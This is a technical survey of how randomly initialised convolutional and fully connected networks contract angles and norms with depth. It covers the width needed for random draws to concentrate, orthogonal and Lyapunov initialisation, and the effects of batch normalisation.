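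Collapse makes training harder because the gradient for a neuron's weights is proportional to the activations entering it. Nachum and colleagues argue that if those activations point in nearly the same direction for every example, each update moves the weights along nearly the same line. Jakub and Nica trained each of 45 fully connected architectures ten times on each of three image data sets, and found lower test accuracy where their formula predicted a smaller final angle. The architectures also differed in depth and width, and each run made only one pass through the data, so the angle may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy.

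### One patch at a time

A convolution applies each kernel to one patch of the image at a time. Let $x_p$ and $y_p$ be the patches of two images at position $p$, and let $\rho_p$ be the cosine similarity between them. Each patch contains $r\times r$ pixels and all their channels. The images wrap around at the edges, and the kernel weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero.

Without an activation function, the convolution preserves inner products on average. If the weights have variance $1/r^2$, the expected product of the two outputs at position $p$ is $\langle x_p,y_p\rangle/r^2$. Each pixel belongs to $r^2$ patches, so the sum over all positions is $\langle x,y\rangle$. This is Nachum and colleagues' convolutional version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss result. With enough kernels, a single random draw comes close to this average.

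With ReLU and a weight variance of $2/r^2$, each position acts as a small fully connected layer whose inputs are the two patches. Define the mean output similarity $\bar\rho_{\text{out}}$ as the expected inner product of the outputs, divided by the square root of the product of their expected squared norms. Nachum and colleagues' formula for it can be written as

$$\bar\rho_{\text{out}}=\sum_p w_p\,\hat R(\rho_p),\qquad w_p=\frac{\|x_p\|\,\|y_p\|}{r^2\,\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

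The input similarity is the same sum without the dual activation, $\rho=\sum_p w_p\rho_p$. Two pairs of images with the same $\rho$ can therefore have different output similarities, depending on how their patches compare.

Two properties of $\hat R$ limit the possible outcomes. It is never below $\rho_p$ and never negative, which gives the lower bound in

$$\max(\rho,0)\le\bar\rho_{\text{out}}\le\frac{1+\rho}2.$$

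The upper bound follows from the convexity of $\hat R$. Since $\hat R(-1)=0$ and $\hat R(1)=1$, convexity gives $\hat R(\rho_p) \le (1+\rho_p)/2$. The weights $w_p$ sum to at most one by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the weighted sum of the $\hat R(\rho_p)$ is at most $(1+\rho)/2$.

For $\rho=0.5$ the bounds are 0.5 and 0.75. Tiny one-channel images with a $1\times1$ kernel, adapted from Nachum and colleagues' examples, reach both.

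| How the patches compare | Example | Output similarity | Output angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, or one of them blank | (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0.71) | 0.50 | 60° |
| Similarity 0.5 everywhere, equal norms | Any fully connected layer | 0.61 | 52° |
| Identical or opposite | (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5) | 0.75 | 41° |

In the last example, the second pixel contributes $-0.25$ to the input similarity. For every kernel, ReLU zeroes the output from either $0.5$ or $-0.5$, so this contribution becomes zero and the similarity rises to $0.75$.

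### Photographs and Gaussian noise

Nachum and colleagues tested where real images fall between the bounds. They drew 200 random pairs from each of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and passed each pair through one random ReLU convolution with 100 kernels. The output similarities were close to the input similarities, near the lower bound, and straight lines fitted to the results had a slope of 0.97. Pairs of Gaussian noise images instead followed the fully connected curve $\hat R$. The ImageNet and noise experiments both used kernels 11 pixels wide.

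The reason is that photographs contain large areas of nearly uniform brightness. Suppose two grey images have constant values $a$ and $b$ within a patch. Brightness is never negative, so the two patches point in the same direction even if one is much darker than the other. Then $\rho_p=1$, and since $\hat R(1)=1$, ReLU leaves the angle between them unchanged. Two such images differ in where they are bright, and the dual activation does not affect the weights $w_p$ that encode this difference.

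The Gaussian images have no uniform areas, because all their pixels are independent except corresponding pixels in the two images, which have correlation $\rho$. For any fixed kernel, the two outputs at a given position are therefore Gaussians with correlation $\rho$, as in the definition of $\hat R$. The random images supply the Gaussian distribution that random weights supply in a fully connected layer, so the result holds on average for any kernel size.

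Only patches that cross an edge can change the similarity of black-and-white images. Nachum and colleagues represent such images as sets $A$ and $B$ of white pixels and use a kernel of width $2s+1$. Their shared boundary $\partial_s(A,B)$ consists of the positions where the patch touches both sets but does not lie entirely inside both. They prove that

$$\big|\bar\rho_{\text{out}}-\rho\big|\le\frac{|\partial_s(A,B)|}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}.$$

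For two rectangles that overlap in $e$ by $f$ pixels, the boundary contains $4s(e+f)$ positions. Two white squares, each 100 pixels wide, that overlap in a strip of 50 by 100 pixels have a similarity of 0.5. With a $3\times3$ kernel the boundary has 600 positions, so the similarity can rise to at most 0.56. Doubling the resolution of both images doubles the boundary but quadruples the area, which halves the possible change.

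The bound is much weaker for large kernels. With the 11-pixel kernels of the ImageNet measurement, the bound on the change for the squares is 0.30, which is looser than the general upper bound of 0.25. The theorem therefore explains why photographs keep their angles, but it does not predict the slope of 0.97.

### Colour and the subtraction of the mean

The argument for grey images fails for some colour images, because uniform patches of different colours can point in different directions. Nachum and colleagues consider an entirely red image and an entirely green one, each with norm one. Every red patch is perpendicular to the green patch at the same position and has the same norm. The output similarity is therefore $\hat R(0)=1/\pi\approx0.32$, as in a fully connected layer, and one convolution reduces the angle from 90 to 71 degrees.

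Most colour photographs avoid this effect because their three channels are nearly identical. In a random sample of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nachum and colleagues measured an average angle of about 12.5 degrees between two channels, and their norms differed by about 9%. Pictures dominated by a single colour are exceptions, but they are rare in these data sets.

Subtracting the mean brightness, a routine step before training, removes the protection. Dark areas become negative, so a uniform dark patch and a uniform bright patch point in opposite directions. An image whose left half is white and one whose top half is white, each black elsewhere, have a similarity of 0.5, and a small random ReLU kernel leaves it almost unchanged. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 from every pixel makes the images agree in two quadrants and have opposite signs in the other two, so their similarity falls to zero. ReLU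 then removes the negative contributions of the quadrants with opposite signs, which raises the output similarity to about 0.5.

In this example, centring the data makes the images perpendicular, but the first layer undoes this. The output similarity equals the upper bound $(1+\rho)/2 = 0.5$, compared with 0.32 for a fully connected layer, so the convolution contracts the angle more. Nachum and colleagues say that removing the mean and normalising the data sharpen the contraction, but they give no measurements of its size.

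They do report that the collapse stops if the weights of every kernel are random but add up to zero. The signals before each activation function then become perpendicular in the deeper layers. A calculation for wide fully connected layers accounts for this. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the outputs for any two inputs share a component along the vector whose entries are all one. That component contributes the constant $1/\pi$ in $\hat R$, and weights that add up to zero cancel it. The similarity before the next activation function is therefore

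$$\frac{\hat R(\rho)-1/\pi}{1-1/\pi},$$

which turns 0.5 into 0.43 and approaches zero when repeated. Batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales each neuron's values over a batch of examples, also prevents the collapse: Nachum, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Batch Normalization Decomposed*, measured typical angles of about 75 degrees after 30 ReLU layers.

### Why orthogonal weights give the same contraction

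Orthogonal weights preserve the angle between two signals until ReLU acts on them. ReLU then contracts the angle by the same amount on average as it does with Gaussian weights. Each row of a random orthogonal matrix points in a uniformly random direction, as a row of independent Gaussian weights does, and the row's length only rescales the neuron's output. If the rows have the same mean squared length, the expected inner product of two outputs is therefore the same for both kinds of weights, at any width. For a delta-orthogonal kernel, the patch-by-patch formula applies with patches of a single pixel.

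Proving that a single draw comes close to this average is harder for orthogonal weights because their entries depend on one another. Martens (2021), in *On the validity of kernel approximations for orthogonally-initialized neural networks*, proved it for one wide layer, but only for activation functions that are bounded and have bounded slopes, which excludes ReLU. Huang, Du and Xu (2020), in *On the Neural Tangent Kernel of Deep Networks with Orthogonal Initialization*, state more broadly that in the limit of infinite width, orthogonal and Gaussian weights give the same similarities through any number of layers, including in convolutional networks and with ReLU. Martens objected to the proof in the third version of that paper because it showed only that each output becomes Gaussian on its own, which does not imply that the outputs are jointly Gaussian.

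Changing the activation function is more effective than changing the weights. For a leaky ReLU with slope $a$ on the negative side, Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, give the dual activation as

$$\rho+\frac{(1-a)^2}{\pi(1+a^2)}\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}-\rho\arccos\rho\right).$$

A slope of 0.5 makes the increase in similarity one fifth as large as with ReLU, so one layer raises the similarity of perpendicular inputs from 0 to 0.06 instead of 0.32. Any fixed slope below one still leads to collapse at great depth. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose the slope according to the network's depth, so that the whole network brings perpendicular inputs to a chosen similarity.

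### From one layer to many

Even a slope as close to one as 0.97 has a large effect over many layers. If every layer closed 3% of the remaining gap between the similarity and one, the similarity of two photographs would rise from 0.5 to 0.63 after 10 layers and to 0.98 after 100.

Later layers need not behave like the first, however, because their inputs are no longer photographs. Kernels with evenly spread weight variance blur bright and dark areas into each other, so the norm gradually becomes the same at every position. The weights $w_p$ then add up to one. Since $\hat R$ is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

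$$\sum_p w_p\,\hat R(\rho_p)\ge\hat R\Big(\sum_p w_p\rho_p\Big)=\hat R(\rho),$$

so from then on each layer contracts angles at least as much as a fully connected one. At a similarity of 0.5, that means closing at least 22% of the gap instead of 3%.

The change takes many layers on a large grid, but pooling and strides speed it up by shrinking the grid.

Delta-orthogonal kernels cause no blurring, but a network that uses them can preserve the angles between some images and greatly shrink the angles between others. Suppose the network has ReLU and no biases, and its inputs are grey images with three equal channels. A pixel of brightness $a$ enters as $a$ times the vector $(1,1,1)$. Scaling a layer's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so the output at that pixel is $a$ times a vector $v$ that is the same for all pixels and all images. The network therefore preserves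 the angle between any two grey images exactly, at any depth and for every draw of the weights that leaves $v$ nonzero. Yet if the same network is wide and 100 layers deep, it brings an entirely red image and an entirely green one to within about 5 degrees of each other.

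## How many channels make the random draw negligible

A dual activation describes the average over all possible draws of the weights, but a network has only one draw. The network's norms and similarities deviate from that average, typically by less with more channels and by more with more layers.

### Filters needed for one layer

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma covers a fully connected layer without an activation function. Choose two inputs with similarity $\rho$, and only then draw the weights of $N$ neurons as independent Gaussians with variance $1/N$. In the form that Nachum and colleagues use, there is a constant $c$ such that

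$$\Pr\big(|\rho_{\text{out}}-\rho|<\varepsilon\big)\ge1-\delta\qquad\text{if}\qquad N>\frac{c\,\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error and $\delta$ is the probability of exceeding it. The number of inputs to the layer does not appear in the formula. Each neuron contributes one independent term to the inner product, and an average of $N$ such terms has a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many neurons. $N$ grows much more slowly as $\delta$ shrinks. Reducing the chance of failure from 1% to one in a million only triples $N$.

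In a convolutional layer, filters take the place of neurons. For two $n\times n$ images and $r\times r$ filters with weight variance $1/r^2$, Nachum and colleagues prove that the inner product of the outputs, averaged over the filters, lies within $\varepsilon$ of $\langle x,y\rangle$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N>\max(K,K^2)\,\log\frac{2n^2}{\delta},\qquad K=\frac{D\,R^2n^2}{r^2\,\varepsilon}.$$

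$R$ is an upper bound on the norm of any patch in either image, and $D$ is an unspecified constant.

Considering each position separately explains the factors. The inner product of the outputs is a sum over $n^2$ positions. At each position, the filters give an estimate of a number no larger than $R^2/r^2$, and an error of at most $\varepsilon/n^2$ keeps the total error within $\varepsilon$. Dividing $R^2/r^2$ by $\varepsilon/n^2$ gives $K$, apart from $D$. The square applies when $\varepsilon$ is small, as in the fully connected case. The $n^2$ inside the logarithm comes from a union bound, which limits the probability of at least one failure to the sum of the individual probabilities. The 2 allows for errors in either direction.

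If both images have norm one, spread evenly over their pixels, then $R^2=r^2/n^2$ and $K=D/\varepsilon$. The number of filters therefore grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ times the logarithm of the ratio of image size to failure probability. At $\delta=0.01$, enlarging the images from 32 to 224 pixels across raises the logarithm from 12.2 to 16.1, which requires about a third more filters.

With ReLU, the corresponding bound for the cosine similarity has a $K$ twice as large, so it requires four times as many filters. The logarithm becomes $\log(6n^2/\delta)$ because the inner product and both norms must be accurate.

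These bounds show how the required number of filters scales, but they don't show how many to use in practice. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$ on 32-pixel images, the linear bound requires about 1,200 filters if $D=1$ and 120,000 if $D=10$. It can also rank images wrongly by difficulty. When $r=3$, it requires 13,000 times as many filters for an image with a single lit pixel, where $R=1$, as for an evenly lit image. The single-pixel image is actually easier, because the squared norm of its output is an average of $9N$ squared Gaussian weights, whereas for the evenly lit image it is an average of only $N$ squared Gaussians.

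Calculating the scatter directly is more useful. For any image of norm one, the squared norm of the output has a variance of at most $2/N$ without an activation function and $5/N$ with ReLU and He's weight variance. The variance equals these limits for uniform images and for fully connected layers. The next table gives the standard deviations in this worst case, using perpendicular inputs to calculate the one for the similarity.

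| Filters | Squared norm, linear | Squared norm, ReLU | Similarity, linear | Similarity, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 256 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1,024 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 4,096 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With 1,024 filters, one ReLU layer takes two perpendicular inputs to a similarity of $0.32\pm0.05$ in about 95% of draws.

### From one pair to a whole data set

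A data set of $m$ images has $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, and a union bound covers all of them if $\delta$ is divided by that number. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form 1.25 billion pairs. Dividing $\delta$ by 1.25 billion raises the logarithm in the linear bound from 12.2 to 33.2, so 2.7 times as many filters are enough for all pairs at once.

The same method cannot cover every possible image, because there are infinitely many. A wide linear Gaussian layer with input dimension $d$ and $N$ neurons has singular values between about $1-\sqrt{d/N}$ and $1+\sqrt{d/N}$. It therefore needs about 100 neurons per input dimension to keep every input's norm within 10% of its original value, or 307,200 neurons for small colour images of 3,072 numbers each. *The Benefits of Over-parameterization at Initialization in Deep ReLU Networks* (Arpit and Bengio, 2019) gives a comparable result for the norms in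 one ReLU layer. It applies a union bound to a fine grid of inputs, and the required width grows roughly in proportion to the input dimension.

### Similarity errors over many layers

In a deep network, each layer receives a similarity that is already slightly off. For a fully connected ReLU network,

$$\rho_{l+1}=\hat R(\rho_l)+e_l,$$

where $e_l$ is the error from the random draw of one layer. The slope of $\hat R$ never exceeds one, so a layer cannot enlarge an error that it receives. After $L$ layers the total error is at most $|e_1|+\dots+|e_L|$.

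To keep this sum below $\varepsilon$, it is enough for each layer to be accurate to $\varepsilon/L$, which takes on the order of $L^2/\varepsilon^2$ neurons per layer. A theorem in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* has this form. It requires on the order of

$$\frac{L^2\log(|S|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

channels, where $|S|$ counts the positions in all the layers, and it holds for $\varepsilon$ up to about $1/L$. The $L^2$ allows for errors that all point the same way. Errors from separately drawn layers partly cancel, and if they behave like independent random steps, their sum grows as $\sqrt L$ and the necessary width only as $L$.

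For smooth, bounded activation functions, the same paper's guarantee weakens much faster with depth. The required width contains the factor $(4C^4)^{L+1}$, where $C\ge1$ bounds the size and slope of the activation function. Even with $C=1$, this factor is about 4 million at ten layers. Some of this growth reflects how these networks actually behave. A hyperbolic-tangent network without biases that keeps its signal at variance one has $\chi_1\approx1.18$, which puts it in the chaotic phase. Each layer therefore enlarges a small gap between two inputs by about 18%.

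In a convolutional network, the overall similarity of two images does not determine their similarity after the next layer, as the patch-by-patch formula showed. Following an error through depth therefore requires the inner product of the two signals and both of their norms at every position. On a 32 by 32 grid, that makes 3,072 numbers per layer, which must all be accurate at once, so the union bound over positions is now useful.

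Fortunately, ReLU does not amplify these local errors if the two patches have equal norms. Suppose that the inner product and both squared norms are each off by at most $\eta$, relative to the squared norm of a patch. If $\theta$ is the angle between the patches, the error in the expected inner product of the outputs is, to first order, at most

$$\frac{\pi-\theta+\sin\theta}{\pi}\,\eta\le\eta.$$

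Averaging over neighbouring positions cannot increase the largest error either, so errors again at most add up from layer to layer. However, a small error in the norm of a dark patch in one image can have a larger effect when that patch is compared with a bright patch in the other.

*Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* avoids this case by requiring every input pixel to be a unit vector. For example, a brightness $t$ between $-1$ and $1$ can be encoded as the point $(\sin(\pi t/2),\cos(\pi t/2))$ on the unit circle. The paper's proofs also assume that every connection has its own weight, although the paper describes the extension to shared convolutional weights as straightforward.

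### A random walk in the norm

Norms are easier to follow than similarities. For one ReLU layer with $n$ neurons and He's weight variance, Arpit and Bengio prove that the squared norm of a fixed input changes by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ with probability at most

$$2\exp\left(-n\left(\frac\varepsilon4+\log\frac{2}{1+\sqrt{1+\varepsilon}}\right)\right).$$

For small $\varepsilon$ the exponent is about $-3n\varepsilon^2/32$. Unlike the convolutional bound, this bound has no unknown constant. It gives a width of about 6,000 neurons to keep the change below 10% in 99% of draws, whereas the Gaussian approximation gives about 3,300. In their own measurements, with 2,000 random inputs and widths from 500 to 4,000, Arpit and Bengio also found that the bound overestimates the necessary width.

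The theorem for $L$ layers multiplies the worst-case changes at each layer, so the squared norm stays between $(1-\varepsilon)^L$ and $(1+\varepsilon)^L$ times its original value. A union bound over layers and training examples gives a lower bound on the probability that this holds. For one input and 100 layers, the theorem would need about 116 million neurons per layer to guarantee a total change below 10% in 99% of draws.

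The width actually needed is far smaller. A Gaussian weight matrix has the same distribution in every direction, so the factor by which a layer multiplies the squared norm is independent of the earlier layers. Each factor has mean one and variance $5/n$. Because the random deviations from one partly cancel across layers, about 330,000 neurons per layer are enough to meet the same target. That is still much wider than any ordinary layer.

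Multiplying the second moments of the factors gives

$$\frac{\mathbb E\,\|x^L\|^4}{\|x^0\|^4}=\prod_{l=1}^{L}\left(1+\frac5{n_l}\right)\approx\exp\left(5\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac1{n_l}\right)$$

for layers of widths $n_1,\dots,n_L$. One layer with 10 neurons thus adds about as much randomness as ten layers with 100. *How to Start Training* (2018) proves that the variation of activation lengths from layer to layer is exponential in the same sum of reciprocal widths. Its experiments on MNIST counted how many passes through the data a network needed to reach 20% test accuracy. The sum predicted this early training speed closely. Putting the same layers in a different order made no difference, and networks with a smaller sum trained faster at every depth.

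The distribution of the norm is lopsided. *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) proves that the logarithm of the norm approaches a Gaussian when depth and width grow together, and uses this to measure how unstable gradients are in ReLU networks. For $L$ layers of equal width $n$, the logarithm of the squared norm has a variance of about $5L/n$ and a mean of about $-5L/(2n)$. With 50 layers of 100 neurons each, the median squared norm is 0.29 of the original, and about two thirds of draws fall between 0.06 and 1.4. The mean squared norm still equals the original because a few draws produce very large norms.

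Convolutional ReLU networks obey a similar limit. With wrap-around edges, a stride of one and $N$ channels in each layer, the variance of at most $5/N$ per layer gives

$$\mathbb E\,\|x^L\|^4\le\left(1+\frac5N\right)^L\|x^0\|^4,$$

whatever the size of the image or the kernel. Keeping the standard deviation of the squared norm below 10% therefore takes at most about $500L$ channels, or 5,000 for ten layers. For a network with 20 layers of 512 channels, the inequality allows a standard deviation of 46%. Images with varied patches scatter less in the first layers, but as kernels blur the positions into each other, this advantage shrinks.

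### Orthogonal weights with normalised activations

An orthogonal matrix removes one source of randomness, since it cannot change the norm of its input. The activation function still can. Lu, Gould and Ajanthan (2020), in *Bidirectionally Self-Normalizing Neural Networks*, choose activation functions that preserve the mean square of both the signal and the gradient. They call $\phi$ Gaussian-Poincaré normalised if

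$$\mathbb E[\phi(z)^2]=\mathbb E[\phi'(z)^2]=1,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

Almost any common activation function meets this condition after scaling and shifting to $a\phi(z)+b$. For the hyperbolic tangent, $a=1.467$ and $b=0.389$. For ReLU, $a=\sqrt2$ and $b=0$, the same correction that He and colleagues put into the weights.

Lu and colleagues prove two theorems about a layer with $d$ neurons and a uniformly random orthogonal weight matrix. In the forward direction, if the input's squared norm divided by $d$ is close to one with probability approaching certainty as $d$ grows, the same holds for the output. In the backward direction, multiplying a fixed vector with bounded entries by the slopes $\phi'$ changes its squared norm by less than any chosen fraction of $d$, again with probability approaching certainty.

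Neither theorem gives a rate, so they can't be used to calculate how wide a 200-layer network must be. The backward theorem assumes the gradient is fixed in advance, but in a real network the gradient and the slopes depend on the same weights. Both theorems assume the slope of the activation function has no jumps, so they apply to smooth versions of ReLU but not to ReLU itself.

Lu and colleagues first tested untrained networks with 200 orthogonal layers of 500 neurons. Normalised activation functions largely eliminated vanishing and exploding gradients. In tests with widths from 100 to 1,500, gradient norms became more equal across layers as width increased. The slopes of individual neurons still varied widely, so these networks were neither nearly linear nor dynamically isometric. An ordinary hyperbolic tangent also gave stable gradients, but only because the activations shrank towards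 zero, where the function is almost linear.

They then trained networks of the same size on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results show what normalisation changed.

| Activation function | Training accuracy, original | Training accuracy, normalised | Test accuracy, original | Test accuracy, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic tangent | 80.84% | 96.39% | 42.71% | 40.95% |
| ReLU | 10.00% | 46.60% | 10.00% | 34.96% |
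| Leaky ReLU | 10.00% | 51.85% | 10.00% | 39.38% |

The original ReLU networks learned nothing, since their accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. Normalisation made them trainable, but it slightly reduced the test accuracy of the hyperbolic tangent networks.

These runs do not test orthogonal weights. Enforcing orthogonality throughout training took too much computation, so Lu and colleagues only kept every row of the weight matrix at norm one, which does not guarantee that the rows are perpendicular. A large square matrix with independent random rows of norm one has singular values spread from about zero to two, like an ordinary Gaussian matrix.

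Preserving norms also does not preserve angles. Lu and colleagues prove that the only normalised activation functions with mean zero are $z$ and $-z$. Every nonlinear normalised activation therefore has a nonzero mean, which adds a shared component to all inputs. For the normalised hyperbolic tangent, one wide layer raises the similarity of perpendicular inputs from 0 to $b^2\approx0.15$, and further layers keep raising it. Adding neurons makes this increase more predictable but does not reduce it.

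### Fluctuations that grow with depth over width

Day, Kahn and Roberts (2023), in *Feature Learning and Generalization in Deep Networks with Orthogonal Weights*, calculated how much the signal varies between draws when the width $n$ is large but finite. They measure the covariance, across random draws, between the squared values of two different neurons in a layer, relative to the square of the signal's variance. This covariance is positive if the layer's norm changes from draw to draw, because its neurons then tend to be large together or small together.

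The linear network without biases is the simplest case. At layer $\ell$, the covariance is

$$\frac{2(\ell-1)}n\ \text{ for Gaussian weights},\qquad-\frac2{n+2}\ \text{ for orthogonal weights}.$$

For depth 50 and width 100, the Gaussian value is $2\times49/100=0.98$ and the orthogonal value is $-2/102\approx-0.02$. The Gaussian formula keeps only the first power of $1/n$, and the exact value is $(1+2/n)^{49}-1\approx1.64$. The orthogonal value does not depend on depth. It is slightly negative because the total norm is fixed, so when one neuron's value is larger, the others have to be smaller.

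Day and colleagues' recursion gives the following first-order values for other activation functions at the same depth and width, with critical weights.

| Activation function | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| ReLU | 2.45 | 1.45 |

With ReLU, each layer adds $5/n$ for Gaussian weights and $3/n$ for orthogonal ones. The extra $2/n$ comes from the Gaussian weight matrix changing the length of the signal. The remaining $3/n$ comes from ReLU, because the share of the squared norm in positive entries varies from draw to draw. Orthogonal weights cannot prevent this, so the fluctuations still grow in proportion to depth.

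The fluctuations in the orthogonal hyperbolic-tangent network stay flat for a less encouraging reason. At its critical setting, a weight variance of one and no biases, the signal shrinks with depth and each layer becomes closer to linear, so the fluctuations settle at the linear network's value. Day and colleagues measured 1,000 random networks with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons. Their results confirmed these predictions at shallow depth but deviated from them in the deeper layers, most clearly for ReLU.

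They also measured quantities related to the neural tangent kernel, which determine how a finite network changes during training. In hyperbolic-tangent networks with 30 hidden layers of only 20 neurons each, these quantities grew by orders of magnitude with Gaussian weights but levelled off at a depth of about 20 layers with orthogonal weights.

Training followed the same pattern. Day and colleagues trained hyperbolic-tangent networks with up to 50 hidden layers of 30 neurons, repeating each configuration ten times on MNIST and five times on CIFAR-10. With Gaussian weights, deeper networks learned more slowly and reached a higher test error. With orthogonal weights, the MNIST learning curves of networks deeper than about 20 layers almost coincided, and the CIFAR-10 curves did so less closely. In ReLU networks, orthogonal weights helped only slightly.

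Orthogonal weights consistently reduced the test error, but only by on the order of a percent. The best networks were shallow, with three hidden layers for MNIST and four for CIFAR-10, and at those depths the two initialisations performed almost identically. Day and colleagues concluded that the practical value of very deep networks of this kind, or of orthogonal weights in them, was unclear.

These networks were all fully connected. The calculation at initialisation also applies to convolutional networks with delta-orthogonal kernels, which treat each pixel separately. The training results do not carry over in this way, because training mixes neighbouring pixels.

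### Fixed width and unlimited depth

The estimates so far assume wide layers. Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026), in *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, instead fix the width and let the depth grow. For leaky ReLU networks without biases, they show that the logarithm of the norm obeys both a law of large numbers and a central limit theorem:

$$\frac{\log\|x^\ell\|}\ell\to\lambda,\qquad\frac{\log\|x^\ell\|-\ell\lambda}{\sqrt\ell}\to\mathcal N(0,\gamma^2).$$

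The number $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. A typical signal scales as $e^{\lambda\ell}$, so it explodes if $\lambda$ is positive and vanishes if $\lambda$ is negative.

Kogler and colleagues derived formulas for $\lambda$ with Gaussian and orthogonal weights. With the standard scales, $\lambda$ is negative at every width they tabulate, as in these values for a slope of 0.1 for negative inputs.

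| Width | $\lambda$, He's initialisation | $\lambda$, orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.822 | −0.533 |
| 8 | −0.188 | −0.123 |
| 32 | −0.040 | −0.024 |
| 128 | −0.010 | −0.006 |
| 1,024 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

At width 128, He initialisation typically shrinks the norm to about 37% of its original value over 100 layers, even though the mean squared norm stays constant. When the width $n$ is large and the negative slope is small, $\lambda$ is close to $-5/(4n)$. This agrees with the drift of $-5L/(2n)$ in the logarithm of the squared norm over $L$ layers of a ReLU network.

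Kogler and colleagues propose Lyapunov initialisation, which enlarges the weights just enough to make $\lambda$ zero. This removes the typical decay, but the logarithm of the norm still varies between draws by an amount proportional to $\sqrt\ell$, so at a fixed width the draw matters more as layers are added. No choice of scale can stabilise both the typical norm and the average one. In a network with 100 layers of ten neurons and a negative slope of 0.1, setting $\lambda$ to zero raises the mean squared norm more than a trillionfold, because rare draws produce enormous outputs. A second version of the method therefore draws the weights several times, with the number of draws proportional to $\sqrt\ell$, and keeps the draw whose average output norm is closest to one.

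On MNIST, with 100 random seeds per method, all the Lyapunov variants clearly outperformed He's, Glorot and Bengio's, and scaled orthogonal initialisation in a network of this size. Choosing among several draws helped in the first few passes through the data, but the version without this step did better later. Networks with 60 layers of two neurons were also trained to fit a degree-five polynomial. After 10,000 steps, the median error among the best 80 of 100 runs was 3.18 with He's initialisation, 0.60 with scaled orthogonal weights, and 0.10 with orthogonal Lyapunov weights chosen from several draws.

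These networks are much narrower than practical image classifiers, and the theorems do not extend to ordinary ReLU. With Gaussian weights, a ReLU layer of $n$ neurons outputs zero with probability $2^{-n}$, and every later layer then outputs zero too. With ten neurons per layer and 100 layers, the network outputs zero in about 9% of draws.

### Outputs and trained weights

An untrained network's predictions depend on the random draw even at unlimited width. Norms and similarities vary little between draws of a wide network because they are averages over many channels. But each output neuron is a single random combination of the last layer's channels, and its value for a given image is a Gaussian random number whose variance does not shrink as the network widens. Two very wide networks can therefore have almost identical similarities in every layer and still rank the ten classes differently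 before training.

The concentration bounds also stop applying once training begins. They assume that the weights are independent of one another and of the images, but a gradient step uses those images to change the weights. The neural tangent kernel stays fixed during training in the limit of infinite width, but it changed by about 10% in Day and colleagues' networks, which had five hidden layers of 30 neurons. In Kogler and colleagues' MNIST runs on very narrow networks with the same architecture and weight distribution, some seeds gave networks that never learned, while the others averaged above 85% accuracy.

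## What normalisation layers do to distances and gradients

Most convolutional image classifiers use normalisation layers, as well as their initial weights, to keep signal norms from drifting with depth. These layers measure and rescale the activations as the network runs, but they also change the distances between inputs and can make the gradients of an untrained network explode.

Suppose that a fully connected layer processes a batch of $B$ examples together, and let $a_{ki}$ be the value of neuron $k$ for example $i$. Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015, takes the mean $m_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ of each neuron's values over the batch and outputs

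$$\gamma_k\,\frac{a_{ki}-m_k}{s_k}+\beta_k.$$

Training adjusts the scale $\gamma_k$ and shift $\beta_k$, which start at one and zero. Layer normalisation instead uses the mean and standard deviation of a single example's values across all neurons in the layer. In a convolutional network, batch normalisation treats each channel as one neuron and computes its statistics over every position of every image in the batch.

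### A batch of two

The smallest possible batch shows how little of the original geometry batch normalisation has to preserve. If a neuron has the values $a$ and $b$ for two examples, with $a>b$, their mean is $(a+b)/2$ and their standard deviation is $(a-b)/2$. The normalised values are therefore

$$\frac{a-\frac{a+b}2}{\frac{a-b}2}=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{b-\frac{a+b}2}{\frac{a-b}2}=-1.$$

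In a batch of two examples, batch normalisation maps the values 0.10 and 0.11 at a neuron to $-1$ and $1$, and it does the same to 3 and 500. If the two examples differ at every one of the $d$ neurons, their outputs are opposites at a distance of $2\sqrt d$, however similar the examples were. Larger batches, and convolutional layers with many positions per image, allow more than two output values, but the output for one image still depends on which other images share its batch.

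Layer normalisation treats each example separately and discards the mean and scale of its activations. Multiplying all of an example's activations by a positive constant, or adding the same number to each, therefore leaves the output unchanged.

### From rank collapse to right angles

Researchers who study normalisation usually collect a layer's activations in a matrix $H$ with one column per example. The rank of $H$ is the number of nonzero singular values. If the rank is one, all examples lie on a single line. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues, 2020) describes how random linear networks with Gaussian weights approach this state. The ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest grows exponentially with depth, so the direction of the output becomes independent of the input.

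They proved that batch normalisation prevents this collapse. Their measure counts only the directions that carry at least a chosen fraction of the average squared signal. Averaged over infinitely many layers of width $d$, the count is at least of order $\sqrt d$. The theorem assumes linear activations, linearly independent inputs, symmetric random weights and a skip connection, which adds each layer's input to a small multiple of its output. It also assumes that the normalisation divides each neuron's values by their root mean square without subtracting the mean. In simulations with a million layers, the $\sqrt d$ growth also appeared without skip connections.

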